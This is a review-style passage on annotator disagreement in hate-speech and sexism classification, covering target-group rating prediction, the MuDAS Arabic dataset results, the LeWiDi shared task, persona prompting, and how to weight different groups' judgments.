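| Any annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
| A target-group member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 | 18% |
| The target group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |

The improvement was somewhat smaller for individual members of the target group than for annotators in general. An error of 0.73 is also large on a scale where "not offensive" is one point from the next step.

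In a check of 100 comments, the system identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least one of them 81% of the time. It would therefore have consulted the wrong people in about a fifth of cases.

Whether annotators thought toxic posts were a problem predicted their ratings better than any other single fact about them. Race alone gave an error of 0.88, no better than the text alone, and gender alone did worse. The system may therefore have learned mainly how strict people are rather than what their groups know. Race, that one opinion and the types of social media people used together predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographic questions did, so annotators could keep more of their personal information private.

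Predicting how the targeted group would rate a statement helps more with missed abuse than with over-flagging. "I saw his ass yesterday" does not attack anyone, so there is no target group whose ratings the system could predict. To avoid wrongly flagging it, the system would have to use the judgments of people who speak the writer's dialect.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the predictions to find texts that should get more labels from a community's members or be judged by a person. They do not want the predictions to replace annotators.

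### What MuDAS adds

A more recent test separates disputed texts from the rest. For a dataset called MuDAS, Bazaid and Zubiaga had panels of three native speakers judge 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. To avoid collecting only explicit abuse, the researchers chose 68 videos on topics such as marriage, work and dress instead of searching for slurs. They also used a language model to pick out extra comments likely to be sexist, so sexist comments are more common in the dataset than on YouTube.

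The annotators were careful, answering 98.3% of clear-cut test items correctly and giving the same answer 93.4% of the time when the researchers repeated 96 comments. Yet they split two to one on 34.1% of the comments, so any two annotators disagreed on about 23% of them, far more often than one annotator contradicted themselves. If slips are random, two annotators had different settled views on about 19% of comments.

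Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models, AraBERT and MARBERT, on majority labels, on soft labels and with one output per annotator. They also prompted GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to give a yes-or-no answer or to estimate how many of the three annotators would say yes. Besides F1, they measured the distance

2|*s* − *ŝ*|

where *s* is the share of annotators who called a comment sexist and *ŝ* is the model's estimate of that share. Zero is a perfect match and 2 the worst possible. The table gives the results for all three dialects together.

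| Model and measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT, F1 | 0.771 | 0.776 | 0.777 |
| AraBERT, distance | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.445 |
| MARBERT, F1 | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.770 |
| MARBERT, distance | 0.516 | 0.471 | 0.449 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, F1 | 0.799 | 0.809 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, distance | 0.467 | 0.398 | – |

Neither alternative to majority labels made a statistically clear difference to the two trained models' F1, on the combined test set or on any single dialect. The distance usually fell, but the change was statistically clear in only five of 16 comparisons.

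Soft labels reduced MARBERT's distance by 0.258 on contested comments but increased it by 0.104 on unanimous ones. Because 31% of the test comments were contested, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out in the averages above.

Soft labels seem to have made the model's estimates less extreme everywhere. For example, its estimated probability that a comment is sexist might fall from 0.95 to 0.80. The distance between the model's estimates and the annotators' split, summed over both classes, then shrinks from 0.57 to 0.27 if two of three annotators called the comment sexist, but grows from 0.10 to 0.40 if all three did.

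A better model would be cautious only about disputed comments, but none of the models could reliably identify them. The best of the trained models gave a disputed comment a more uncertain score than a unanimous one 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. For a simple model based on word counts, the figure was about 60%. This limits the plan of sending disputed texts to moderators, since the models would miss many of them and send many undisputed texts too.

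### Religious advice and missed sexism

GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models had similar F1 scores but made opposite mistakes. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false positives, depending on the dialect, even though its prompt included the definition of sexism the annotators used. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both trained models got right. Of these, 35 gave advice on religion or modesty, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. One Egyptian comment said that wearing the hijab was an obligation for Muslim women, not a choice.

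All three annotators labelled 23 of the 35 religious comments not sexist, so these errors do not come from the two men on each panel outvoting the woman. They may reflect a bias against religious content or a different idea of sexism, but the data don't show which. In either case, a site that used GPT-5.6 Terra would remove ordinary religious discussion that local annotators accept.

The trained models more often missed sexism without obvious insults. Both missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. Many of these comments prescribed a woman's role, such as obeying her husband, or put a generalisation about women inside a longer story. All three annotators had labelled 35 of the 73 sexist. One person classified all these errors, so the categories are approximate, but the direction of the errors doesn't depend on the categories.

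Most models performed worst on Egyptian Arabic, and neither the share of contested comments nor the strength of the dialect explained most of the gap. Three annotators per dialect cannot represent a country, and the researchers plan to have new Egyptian annotators relabel some of the comments.

### A competition in predicting disagreement

The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks are competitions in which teams test their methods on the same data. The 2023 edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the next edition, which moved to sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference between sentences. That edition provides little direct evidence about offensive language, although irony is a common reason for misreading such language.

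Fifteen teams submitted predictions of the share of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's own label, or both. One team trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then showed it as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible. Another gave its model ten examples per annotator. Both teams calculated the shares from their predictions for individuals. A team that used demographic information found that nationality and ethnicity helped most, whereas demographics added little in the studies of toxicity ratings.

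For yes-or-no labels, the organisers scored predictions of each annotator's answer by the share that were wrong. This error rate is easy to interpret but gives a weak incentive to predict dissent. When three annotators split two to one, a system that predicts the majority's answer for all of them is still right about two. Reporting the error rate separately for outvoted annotators would show whether a system had learned anything about them.

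### Asking a model to play a member of the group

Persona prompting is much cheaper than collecting labels. A developer tells a language model to judge a text as, say, a Black woman would.

Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, tested this with eight combinations of race and gender. They compared the models' labels with those of real annotators from each group. They tried a plain persona prompt, a version that another model had repeatedly rewritten to improve its accuracy, and a "value profile" that summarised a group's values from 14 labelled examples.

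On average, all three kinds of persona prompt beat a prompt without a persona. The plain one improved predictions for White and Asian annotators and Hispanic men, but made little difference for Black women or Native American men and made predictions worse for Hispanic women. It failed for some of the groups that most need a remedy. The other two prompts did not improve predictions for Hispanic women either.

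When given a persona, the models tended to label more texts inoffensive. This hurt accuracy most on texts labelled by Hispanic women, because they had labelled 65% of their texts offensive, the highest share of any group. That share does not show that Hispanic women are stricter, because the groups labelled different texts.

The best results came from a small program that combined the answers to all four prompts. But it was trained on real labels from members of each group, so a developer would still have to recruit some of them.

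Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, also found that personas improved the classification of hate speech, but the words the models gave as reasons matched human annotators' reasons less well. The simulated groups did not resemble the real ones, and different personas mostly agreed with each other. The improvement may therefore have come more from the extra instructions than from any insight into a group.

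Prompt wording is another source of uncertainty. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) finds that prompts from 47 papers vary in how they tell the model to adopt a role and how they signal the person's demographics. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) describes a more elaborate technique that uses outside knowledge to write a persona with its own beliefs and experiences.

Adding detail to a persona doesn't remove the risk of stereotyping, because a single persona has one set of beliefs and the people it represents disagree. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B strongly favoured one rating of a comment on which four real women had disagreed. A company could present such an answer as the view of women without asking any women.

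### Recruiting members of the group

Real in-group annotators can explain what a model or an outsider has misunderstood. *Dealing with Disagreements* cites a study of tweets about gangs in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled aggression differently from graduate students. It is less clear how much their labels improve a classifier, because none of the studies above trained one copy of a model on in-group labels and another on out-group labels, then asked other group members to judge the results.

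The work also exposes annotators to abusive comments. In MuDAS, the one woman on each panel read over 2,100 comments, and the majority called about 740 to 1,140 of them sexist. The researchers paid annotators £15 an hour, warned them about the content and let them stop at any time, and nobody withdrew.

Larger projects could spread the work among more people, but not if few annotators belong to the group. If a group makes up 13% of the annotators and a developer wants its members to cast three of the five votes on every text, they would have to do 60% of the labelling. Each member would then judge ten times as many texts as an annotator outside the group.

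Sending annotators only the texts that concern their own group would reduce how much they read, but the better the system became at recognising the target of abuse, the more abuse aimed at their group they would have to read. Fleisig and colleagues point out that in countries that persecute a group, its members may not be safe identifying themselves to a researcher. Detailed records of annotators' identities and opinions can also reveal who they are.

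Someone must also decide who belongs to the minority group. Bazaid and Zubiaga at first accepted anyone living in the relevant country. After some participants' labels diverged markedly from the others', they required annotators to be citizens who had been born there and still lived there. The stricter rule makes annotators more likely to know the dialect and culture, but excludes people such as a Saudi woman who grew up in London or a lifelong resident of Riyadh with a foreign passport. The divergent labels that prompted the rule might have been mistakes or minority views.

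### Who sets the weights?

In the earlier example, 70% of a group and 20% of everyone else found a coded insult offensive. On a jury of 12, the group would need at least eight seats for the expected share of jurors who object to exceed half. The harmless in-group remark drew objections from 20% of the group and 60% of the others, so four seats would bring the expected share below half. A developer who gave the group four seats would protect the harmless remark but still fail to flag the insult.

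Giving the group eight seats would correct both decisions. But if it kept eight seats for every comment, it could also outvote members of another group on insults aimed at them. Varying the number of seats by subject avoids that, but someone has to write the rule, which must also cover comments in which two minorities insult each other.

Developers who use majority votes or soft labels also decide how much different views count, but they do so less visibly, through their choice of annotators. Even if a model predicted every annotator's judgement perfectly, someone would still have to choose whose judgement to follow.

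Gordon and colleagues argue that developers should make this choice openly. They acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They propose that companies publish the make-up of their juries, let the people affected object to it, and offer a public version of the tool so anyone can see how a different jury would have decided. The company would remain responsible for the jury's decisions.
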